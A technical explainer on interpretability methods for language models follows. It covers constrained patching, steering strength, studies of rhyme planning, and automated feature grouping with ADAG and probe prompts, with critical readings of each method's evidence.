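A supernode diagram implies predictions about the original model. If the "Texas" box leads to "say Austin", then weakening the Texas features should weaken "say Austin", make the answer "Austin" less likely, and leave "say a capital" roughly as it was. Researchers test these predictions by changing all the features in a group at once, running the model, and comparing the effects on the other groups and the output with the arrows in the diagram. Completeness and replacement scores can't substitute for this test, because they are calculated from the graph and would stay the same even if the model worked differently.

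When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features and "say Austin" weakened, while "say a capital" hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Both results match the diagram, but how much further support they give it depends on the details of the method.

### Constrained patching

A feature in a CLT can write to every later layer, so the experimenter has to choose the layers in which to change its output. Ameisen and colleagues use a method that they call constrained patching:

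1. Run the model on the prompt, and store the output of each MLP layer and all the attention patterns.
2. Choose a new activation for every feature in the group, often the original value with its sign reversed.
3. Choose a range of layers. In each of them, replace what the features originally wrote with what they would write at their new activations.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let later MLP layers compute theirs as usual. Keep the attention patterns from the first run throughout.
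5. Measure the total activation of each other supernode as a fraction of its original value, and check how the output probabilities have changed.

In step 3, the new MLP output of layer ℓ is

y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + Σ_i (a′_i − a_i) d_iℓ

where y_ℓ is the stored output, a_i and a′_i are the old and new activations of feature i, and d_iℓ is what one unit of that feature writes to layer ℓ.

Adding the change at each layer during an ordinary run could count the same effect twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP may produce its part of the feature's output in response to layer 2. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and the experimenter would add the layer-3 change on top of that.

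Constrained patching avoids this, but it also makes some of the results automatic. For example, a path might run from feature A in layer 1 to B in layer 3 to C in layer 8, with a patching range that ends at layer 5. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B is a fixed linear calculation, the same one that produced the edge in the graph. B must therefore change as predicted, so the experiment provides no new evidence about that edge. The informative result is whether C and the output change too. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as their most important evidence.

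Because constrained patching freezes attention, it also can't detect changes in where the model attends, which the graph misses too. In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe "iterative patching", which recomputes the features layer by layer and so captures knock-on effects inside the range. They consider it less suitable for checking arrows because repeatedly converting between features and model activations can cause cascading errors.

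### The acronym, Michael Jordan and 36+59

In the acronym experiments, suppressing the group for each word weakened the group for its first letter. The "say DA_" group weakened when the researchers suppressed either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group, as expected if it combines the two letters.

When the prompt was "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group. This is good evidence that the two paths in the diagram run in parallel, because if the name acted mainly through the "sport" features, suppressing the name group should have weakened them as well. Suppressing the intermediate "basketball discussion" group also had a large effect on the answer.

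When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" group on the addition problem 36+59, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, but the "sum is about 92" features stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the "sum is about 92" features and left the last-digit pathway mostly intact.

Haiku confidently answered 98 when "ends in 6" was suppressed, and it answered 91 when "ends in 9" was suppressed. In the first case, the size features still put the answer in the nineties, and the model may have added the remaining 9 to itself, getting 18 and so a final digit of 8. By the same reasoning, the second answer should have been 92, since 6+6=12. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

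Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place and get the last digit wrong, so they still support the separation between the pathways. But the account of how the model arrives at a particular wrong digit failed the first time anyone could check it. It would have looked convincing if the researchers had reported only the 98.

### How hard to push, and where

The experimenter chooses how strongly to steer. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply a group's activations by −1, and sometimes by larger negative numbers, although setting them to zero seems the natural way to remove the group. In the invented example from the start, the Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 onto the Austin feature, so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. Setting the Texas feature to zero lowers the input by 2, while multiplying its activation by −1 lowers the input by 4.

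| Steering factor | Texas activation | Total input to the Austin feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5 | 8 |
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 6 |
| −1 | −5 | 4 |
| −5 | −25 | −4 |

Ablation removes the quarter of the Austin feature's input that the Texas feature supplied. A factor of −1 removes twice that, and a factor of −5 could switch the Austin feature off. Transcoder features never have negative activations in normal use, so negative factors also put the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself.

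Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They often have to steer negatively to change the output meaningfully, and when they add a feature from another prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. They suspect these strengths are necessary because the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely, even when the features play the expected roles. Constrained patching is part of the reason, since it changes a group's contribution only up to the end of the patched layer range. Error nodes and features the analyst left out of the group probably also carry some of the same information.

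A group may need a strong push because the intervention reaches only part of an important mechanism, but a group that plays only a minor role would need one too. In the acronym graph, "say _A" has little effect on the answer at −1 and a visible one at −5. The group contains a single feature and acts on the output indirectly, so the graph predicts a weak effect. Without such an explanation, it would be hard to tell whether the stronger push made up for an incomplete test or exaggerated the role of an unimportant group.

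The end of the layer range also affects the result. The "Analytics" features influence "DAG" mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, so most of the effect disappears if the range covers those groups and holds their outputs fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore try several end layers for each group and report the one with the largest effect on the output. This is a sensible way to test whether a group *can* affect the answer, but the results are best cases, and a fair comparison would give randomly chosen groups the same search over end layers.

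Some of their broader measurements don't involve this search. When they ablated the features in the graphs for 20 prompts, they also measured the effect on later features, always using a range of three layers. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. That is fairly high, but like the influence ranking, it ignores signs.

The researchers also applied the same disturbances to the original model and to the version of it that the graph describes. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The gap between them grew considerably over further layers, especially in size, so long paths are less trustworthy than short ones. The researchers describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse".

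### What a passed test supports

Suppose an experimenter suppresses a group labeled "Texas" and the model stops answering "Austin". This could be evidence that the group matters to the output, that its arrows are right, or that its label is right, but it doesn't support all three equally.

A change in the model's output when a labeled group is steered is the most direct evidence that the group matters, provided that steering other active features just as hard doesn't have the same effect. Few of the 2025 case studies include this control, though Birardi and Paulo use matched random groups in their entity swaps.

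Testing the arrows between groups takes more than suppressing one group and measuring the output. Haiku's graph has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a drop in "Austin" after suppressing the Dallas features doesn't show that the effect went through Texas. The experimenter could suppress the Dallas features again while holding the Texas features at their original values. If most of the drop disappeared, that would indicate that most of the effect goes through the Texas features.

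Suppressing a feature on a single prompt is often almost useless for testing its label. The 6-and-9 addition feature, which the researchers first labeled "the sum ends in 5", directly promotes answers ending in 5. Suppressing it on 36+59 should therefore disrupt the final 5 whichever label is right, so an analyst with the wrong label would still see the result they predicted.

A better test is to change the problem and see whether the feature still fires. The operand plot does this without steering.

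Output labels need a different experiment. The researcher activates the feature in unrelated text and checks whether the predicted word appears. Swapping in features from another prompt, as in the Texas-to-California experiment, comes closer to testing a label than suppression does, because "Sacramento" is a specific prediction. The result is still not conclusive, since features that meant only "the capital is Sacramento" would have produced the same answer. To help rule that out, a researcher could inject the California features into a question about a state's largest city and check whether the model answers "Los Angeles".

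### Does the model plan its rhymes?

Most published circuits have had no tests beyond those in the original paper, but rhyme planning is an exception. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, although they had expected the model to improvise and pick a rhyme at the end.

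Suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a line ending in "habit". The researchers also suppressed both words and injected "green" at each token in turn, which affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. They concluded that the model chooses candidate rhymes in advance and writes toward them. However, they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the CLT sometimes misses the features.

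Hanna and Ameisen (2026) split planning into two conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to say "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" next anyway, so the example satisfies only the first condition.

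They started with a task where the model prepares for a later word by choosing a single earlier one. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose circuits they studied, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest always wrote "a".

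Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features by rule rather than by eye. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt, and it had to either promote the planned word or have that word appear in at least five of its top ten excerpts. On "an" examples, setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change did much on "a" examples, probably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting the same number of random active features didn't help.

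They then tested the arrows between the groups. An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, because its output vector lines up with the word. To check this, they repeated the steering while holding all the other features fixed, which blocks any path through intermediate features. The effects became much weaker, as expected if the "accountant" features act partly through separate "say a/an" features.

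The researchers also steered these features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often produced the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This supports the label, since the features promote the word even when the prompt doesn't suggest it.

The results were similar for choosing between "is" and "are". Steering had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish, apparently because few planning features were active.

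### Rhymes in other models

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength, values they found by manual search. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a sizeable effect, given that even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering, and it is good evidence of forward planning.

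Steering also changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling would. If this were backward planning, the new words should also make the new rhyme easier to reach. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and let the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either one, so the new words did not clearly prepare for the ending.

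Their graphs suggest a simpler strategy, in which "near end of line" features cause the model, near the end of the second line, to attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. On couplets where rhyming accuracy had been 100%, suppressing these features cut it to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Constrained patching with frozen attention could not have tested this explanation, because the attention patterns had to be free to change.

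In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a future word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one intermediate word, and removes the future word. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

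They applied the same procedure, which uses SAE features, to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the rest were unclear. Some were ambiguous because the future word was already in the prompt. In others, strong suppression produced nonsense, and it is hard to say whether the suppression removed a plan or broke the model.

In one of their planning cases, a feature passes a causal test but its interpretation is doubtful. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number, and the model uses the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. A layer-0 feature on the word "find" promotes the token "2", and suppressing it makes the model write a faulty recursive function without the 2. Nainani and colleagues take this as the earliest sign of a plan to write the 2 in "n+2". But "find" is at position 18 in the prompt, which, judging by their standard wording, is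 in the opening phrase "Write a function to find". The model can't have planned the formula at that point because it hasn't yet read the word "tetrahedral". The feature evidently matters to the output, perhaps because suppressing it disturbs how the model reads the task, but "planning to write 2" looks like the wrong label.

### Do the middle words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning, using a method that needs no features or labels. They averaged a model's activations at the ends of 85 lines with one rhyme, did the same for 85 lines with another, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. They added 1.5 times this vector at the single token and layer where it worked best. The method changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion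 parameters.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, turned off the steering, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, only the remaining words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as well as the original rhyme from unsteered ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters up.

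Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also differ. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place, and in their main comparison the steering is also still on. Either could influence the rhyme strongly enough to hide a small contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to such a contribution.

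The steering vector may also carry a line's subject along with its rhyme, so its effect may not come from planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness and the sky, and a second line on the same subject would tend to end in a similar word even if the model hadn't planned it. Comparing lines on the same subject with different rhymes would help separate the two. For now, forward planning of rhymes looks well established in many models, but the evidence for backward planning in couplets is mixed.

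The location of the plan also varies. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, investigated this in 14 models. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. In the largest model of each of the three families, these clearly outperformed classifiers trained one token later, which suggests that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line break.

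They then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a prompt with a different rhyme. When they did this in all layers, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time, and no other model did so more than 7% of the time. Replacing the state at the last word of the line in the same way worked in most models, and in Llama-3.1-70B it worked 75% of the time. In the two models where they tried it, replacing the state at the last word with zeros, or with the state from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the new rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

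In most of these models, an analyst could correctly label a feature on the line break "rhymes with -ight" and still be wrong to draw an arrow from it to the final word.

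## Automatic grouping by measured behavior

When analysts group features by label, a wrong label puts a feature in the wrong group. Two pipelines are designed to avoid this by measuring what each unit does before labeling it. In *ADAG*, published in April 2026, Aryaman Arora and colleagues group units that draw on the same words in the prompt and push the output in the same direction. Birardi and Paulo run each feature on a few probe prompts (short test sentences) and group features by where they fire.

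### Attribution profiles

ADAG can work with transcoder features, but Arora and colleagues used the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Earlier work had found that neuron circuits are about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. A graph of neurons also needs no error nodes to account for a transcoder's mistakes. The graph includes each neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely outputs.

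For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG computes an "attribution profile", which consists of two lists of numbers:

input_i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output_j = m × ∂z_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector for input token i, and z_j is the score of candidate output j. Each derivative measures how much one quantity changes when the other changes slightly, with attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model frozen. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 6, with 4 from "Dallas", 1.5 from "capital" and 0.5 from "state". These three numbers are its input list. If each unit of activation raises the score of "Austin" by 0.3 and lowers the score of "Houston" by 0.1, its output list is 1.8 and −0.6.

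These lists include the earlier words that made a neuron fire and its indirect effects on the output, which top activations and logit effects leave out. To find out how much this matters, the researchers traced activations back to the input tokens for 128 random neurons in each layer, using the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. The researchers also looked for the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the correct next word, and more than half the time it was at an earlier position in the text.

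The measurements exclude the start-of-text token, so the results describe how the remaining attribution is distributed. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that token, probably because attention heads attend to it by default. Like attribution graphs, the profiles can't show why the model attended to a particular token.

### From profiles to groups

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and combines the results a and b with a harmonic mean:

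similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their input similarity is 0.9 and their output similarity is −0.5. The plain mean is 0.2, which would still count as a weak link. ADAG replaces −0.5 with 0 and takes the harmonic mean, which is then 0. The harmonic mean also penalizes a pair that matches well on only one side, since 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45 instead of the plain mean of 0.6.

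ADAG then averages the similarity over all the prompts in which both neurons survived pruning. If a pair appears together in only one prompt, its score comes from that prompt alone but counts as much as a score based on fifty.

The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network with a link between every pair of neurons. In matrix form it uses

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

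where S is the table of similarities, D holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others, and I is the identity matrix. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply k coordinates for each neuron, and strongly linked neurons end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the points into k groups. The researchers choose k by hand. They used 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

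They compared several methods on the capitals questions. With 64 groups, the results included these:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite output effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, normalized | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Plain mean, not normalized | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
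| K-means on the joined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined lists | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The first measure is the standard deviation of group size divided by the mean, so a high value usually means that one group contains most of the neurons. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last column counts pairs of neurons in the same group whose effects on every output have opposite signs.

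ADAG has the best balance of the three, but the harmonic mean contributes only a little to that. Replacing it with a plain mean raises the share of opposed pairs from 0.0% to 0.5%, while dropping the normalization by D raises it to 11.7%. The silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, so many neurons probably lie near a border between groups. The researchers chose these three criteria themselves, before any test of whether people find such groups useful.

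### How the groups get their names

ADAG averages the input and output lists over the members of a group, and language models write a description of each averaged list. Each description's simulation score measures how well a second model can predict the numbers from it.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones, using eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question. An expert saw the same evidence as the model and described each group. The average scores for input descriptions were nearly equal, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the model. The model scored much higher on output descriptions, at 0.812 against 0.648.

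The comparison somewhat favors the model because ADAG generated 20 descriptions for each list and kept the one with the best score. The paper reports elsewhere that using 20 candidates instead of five substantially improved scores for input descriptions. A human who could keep the best-scoring of 20 attempts would presumably improve too. The averages also hide large differences between groups. On the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the human scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

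Another model condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words, and this step looks unstable. The paper's appendix lists the capitals groups twice, with the same numbers but different labels, perhaps because the summarizing model ran twice. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in the other. Group 36 changes from a specific place, "Los Angeles California", to a general category, "state tokens".

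The researchers also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect whether a chat model gives unsafe medical advice. Group 16 is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. After steering it, they concluded that it seems to handle general instruction-following, which neither label suggests. So even when neurons are grouped by measurement, the group's name can still depend on a language model's choice of words.

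### Dallas and Texas in one box

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline without human help. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. The researchers set the neurons in each group to zero, one group at a time.

| Group set to zero | Likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
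| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Removing any of the other 21 groups they tested on this prompt left the probability of "Austin" between 94% and 97%. This is a rough control, since the groups may differ in size, but it shows that removing an arbitrary group doesn't have these effects. The results also fit the labels well. Without the "capital city" neurons the model names the state, and without the "Dallas Texas" neurons its output becomes uncertain about which state is meant. The prefix "not" marks a group that suppresses what its label names, and removing one of these groups slightly raised the probability of "Austin". Analysts who work by hand tend to leave out such opposing units, so a method that gives these units their own box is an improvement.

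But ADAG's grouping hides the most famous step in this circuit, from "Dallas" to "Texas", by putting both in a single group, "Dallas Texas". People who grouped the same model's neurons by hand kept the two separate, and the arrow between them is the evidence that the model first works out the state. ADAG's similarity measure makes this merging likely, because a neuron that detects the word "Dallas" and a later one that represents Texas both trace back to the token "Dallas" and both end up promoting "Austin". Their profiles can be nearly identical even though one feeds the other. More groups might separate them, but the similarity score doesn't reward keeping the steps of a computation apart.

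The state group also matters less on another question, where the correct answer is "Sacramento". Removing the group labeled "Los Angeles California" left that answer at 89.1%, so the information about California evidently reaches the output through other neurons too.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, and found a cleaner circuit with fewer weak groups. Setting one group, labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", to zero cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. That result suggests the group concerns capitals in general, as the paper's text also describes it, but a reader searching the diagram for the causes of "Austin" would probably skip a box with Sacramento in its name.

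Addition was harder. The team traced all 10,000 two-digit problems in about six hours on four GPUs and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. Some groups are recognisable from the operand plots that Ameisen and colleagues used. One responds mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, though its label, "sums near 42", leaves out the second range. For 18+24, however, setting any one group to zero or doubling it did not change the top answer. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku give a wrong answer to 36+59, but that experiment used a different model and stronger steering. With 256 groups, ADAG may also have split each mechanism into so many parts that the others can compensate when one is changed. Removing the group that responds to even sums did have a small effect consistent with its role, raising the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%.

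### Probe prompts and activation signatures

Birardi and Paulo work with CLT features in Gemma-2-2B. They keep the most influential features in the graph, which together account for 95% of the influence in their standard setup. A language model then lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probes that keep the prompt's sentence structure but change its content. The earlier table for feature 74108 shows the five probes for the Dallas prompt.

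The pipeline runs every feature on every probe and condenses the results into a short "activation signature". The signature records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and what share of its peaks fall on function words such as "is" and "the". Two other entries are calculated like this:

function-word lead = 100 × (highest on a function word − highest on a content word) / highest overall

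concentration = (peak − mean) / peak

The second value is the median over the probes on which the feature is active. A feature that fires at 10 on one token of a ten-token probe and nowhere else has a mean of 1 and a concentration of 0.9. One that fires at about 10 on every token has a concentration near 0.

Fixed thresholds turn the signature into one of four roles. The software checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match:

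| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dictionary (detects one word) | same peak token on at least 80% of probes, and no other peak token |
| Say X (promotes an output) | function-word lead of at least 50, at least 90% confidence that it peaks on function words, and layer 7 or later |
| Relationship (fires broadly) | concentration below 0.45 |
| Concept (detects related words) | layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of peaks on content words, or function-word lead below 50 |

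Feature 74108 fires only on function words and is in layer 20, so it meets the rule for a "say X" feature. A researcher who disagrees with a result can see which threshold produced it, which is an advantage over clustering with eigenvectors.

The first rule doesn't check what kind of word a feature peaks on, so a late output feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would count as a detector of the word "is". The last rule is broad and catches most of what the others miss, so "concept" is partly a category for leftovers.

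Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits, then held them constant for the main experiments. They list threshold sensitivity as unmeasured in their limitations, but an appendix reports a partial test on about 8,000 features. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of the features, which means that few features lie close to a border. Nobody has tested whether different thresholds would change steering results. The same appendix suggests that four roles are too few, since three clustering methods selected between 8 and 13 groups. The four roles seem to be a reasonable simplification of a finer structure.

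### Names taken from nearby words

After assigning a role, the software names the feature and merges all features with the same role and name into a supernode. It names a dictionary or concept feature after the content word that activates it most. For a "say X" feature, it starts from the function word where the feature peaks and looks up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word, searching forward from some function words, such as "is", and backward from others, such as "of". The list of 87 function words is English, and the pipeline produced incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

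A name can therefore only use a word that appears in the text. Feature 9574 in layer 11 fires at 22.4 on the last word of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where a founder's name should come next. It also fires weakly before "Larry Ellison" and before phrases containing the word "founder". The pipeline names it "Say (founder)". "Say the name of a founder" fits the strongest activation better, and the difference matters when determining whether the feature promotes the word "founder" or a founder's name.

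Fifteen features appear in both the Dallas graph and a matching graph for Oakland, labeled "Say (Austin)" in the first and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. Birardi and Paulo consider the new labels appropriate because the answer has changed. But apart from its strength, what a feature writes to the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so a feature can hardly be specific to Austin on one prompt and to Sacramento on the other. Many of these features probably promote capitals, place names or answers in general. If so, the "Say (Austin)" box mixes features that select Austin with features that would support any capital.

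Other features change groups for no apparent reason. Among features shared by the graphs of two different states, 77% stayed in the same group, 16% moved to the corresponding group for the new state, and 7% moved to an unrelated group. For prompts about books, 40% moved to unrelated groups, which Birardi and Paulo attribute mostly to trouble matching literary names.

On the Dallas graph, the pipeline puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". These groups make up the automated subgraph mentioned earlier, which has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Unlike ADAG, probe prompting keeps "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, because the probes use the two words in different places. The groups are large, averaging 57 features each. The pipeline takes only 14 to 24 minutes per graph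 on a single GPU.

### The entity-swap test

Birardi and Paulo also test the groups by intervention, because coverage scores can't show whether the names are right. They take two prompts of the same kind, suppress the groups for the first answer, add the groups for the second, and check whether the model gives the second answer.

One experiment swaps Indiana features for Minnesota features. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, and Gemma normally answers "Indianapolis". The experimenters add −2 times the original contribution of each selected Indiana feature, which reverses its effect, and 20 times the contribution of each corresponding Minnesota feature. The answer changes to "St", the start of "St. Paul". They let the attention patterns change, so the result isn't an automatic consequence of freezing them.

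Each kind of prompt has three concepts that can be swapped: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). All seven combinations are tried. If a swap fails at the default strength, other strengths are tried to find one that works. Most successful swaps need a strength near 2.4 or 6.9 instead of 20.

They compare the labeled groups with two kinds of control. A matched random set contains the same number of features from each layer, drawn from outside all the concept groups. It controls for how many features the experimenter changes and where they are in the network. The "top-K" control consists of the most influential features in the graph, just enough to match the total influence of the labeled features. It usually contains fewer features than the labeled groups, so neither control matches both number and influence.

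The table shows how often each method produced the target answer. In the third column, the combination of concepts can differ for each pair of prompts. The fourth column is for the single combination that did best in that domain, at the default strength.

| Task | Pairs | Labeled groups, best result per pair | Labeled groups, one combination | Random sets | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
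| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Two of the top-K figures cover fewer pairs than the others. The painters figure comes from 56 pairs, and the founders figure seems to come from 90, because the reported counts and percentages don't fit 132.

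### What choosing the best result adds

The headline success rates take the best of several attempts for each pair. The labeled groups have up to 14 attempts (seven combinations at up to two strengths), the random control has up to six (three sets at up to two strengths), and Top-K has only one set.

This inflates the labeled results, most clearly for state capitals, where the success rate is 72.8% with a free choice and 43.6% when the same combination is used for every pair. But it can't explain the whole gap. If random attempts were independent, raising the number of attempts from six to 14 would increase the random success rate for founders from 7.6% to about 17%, still far below 41.7%. For capitals, it would rise from 0.7% to less than 2%.

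The random results for capitals also contain an error. Individual random sets at the default strength reportedly succeeded 4.6% of the time, but taking the best result from three such sets, with extra attempts at other strengths, gave a success rate of only 0.7%. The best of several attempts can't do worse than the average attempt, so the two figures probably come from different scoring rules. Even if 4.6% is right, the labeled groups do far better.

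The painting results are much weaker. On the 56 pairs with a top-K result, the labeled groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and top-K 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some successes are also doubtful. In a swap from a painting by Georges Seurat to one by Claude Monet, the probability of "Claude" never rose much above 6% and "Georges" remained more likely. The swap still counted as a success, which Birardi and Paulo describe as a hit "in name only". They suspect that first names are poor targets because a name like "Claude" has many uses unrelated to painting.

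For the other tasks, the swaps are good evidence that the groups contain information about the right answer. Swapping only the features for the book changed the author on 63.3% of pairs, while swapping only the features for the author worked on 10.0%. It would be hard to explain why the book features, the middle group, change the answer so often if that group were just an analyst's invention. In the capitals task, swapping the state features alone worked on 24.1% of pairs, and swapping the capital features alone worked on 19.8%.

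Adding the input features usually lowered the success rate. Swapping the character along with the book and author, for example, cut it from 66.7% to 5.6%. This may be because the prompt still names the original character, which conflicts with the added features. Swapping all three concepts by default therefore understates what the groups can do, so it is reasonable to choose among combinations. A fairer procedure would choose the combination on one set of prompts and measure success on another.

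Failed swaps can provide evidence about labels. When the researchers tried to change Microsoft Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, by swapping only the "company" features, the model's output shifted toward "Rift", an Oculus headset, instead of the founder's name. The features labeled as the company seem to represent its product. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital, which suggests that the Kansas group represents Kansas cities in general.

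### Automated and human groups on Dallas

The Dallas prompt is the only one in these experiments with an available human-made grouping. Birardi and Paulo used it to redirect prompts about the other 49 states to "Austin". The table counts the states where at least one attempt worked.

| Features added for Austin | States redirected (of 49) | Average features per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automated groups | 40 | 96.5 |
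| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 | 200 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to favor either method. But the human groups get nearly the same result with about 1/24 as many features, and they tend to work at lower steering strengths. An analyst who wants to explain the circuit to someone else would probably prefer them.

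The human groups supplied only half of each swap. No human had annotated the graphs for the other 49 states, so the automated pipeline chose what to suppress in every condition. The test therefore compares two ways of choosing the features that promote "Austin", and it can't show how well people would have done if they had chosen both halves. The human groups also seem to come from a different type of transcoder, which could affect how well steering works.

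In an earlier version of the top-K test, the most influential features kept the labels the pipeline had given them, so the software could swap only the features for the state, say, or only those for the capital. With these labels, the top 200 features redirected 82% of the states, as many as the automated groups did, compared with 2% without the labels. Birardi and Paulo replaced this version because it gave the control the benefit of the pipeline's labels. But the comparison suggests that much of the method's success comes from identifying which influential features to leave out. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the result, because the shuffled labels also got seven combinations and never succeeded.

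### Random sets suppress the answer too

The random controls show that an answer disappearing when a group is suppressed can mean very little. The table gives the percentage of swaps using all three concepts at the default strength in which the original answer disappeared.

| Task | Labeled groups | Matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Book authors | 64.4% | 88.1% |
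| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 74.4% |

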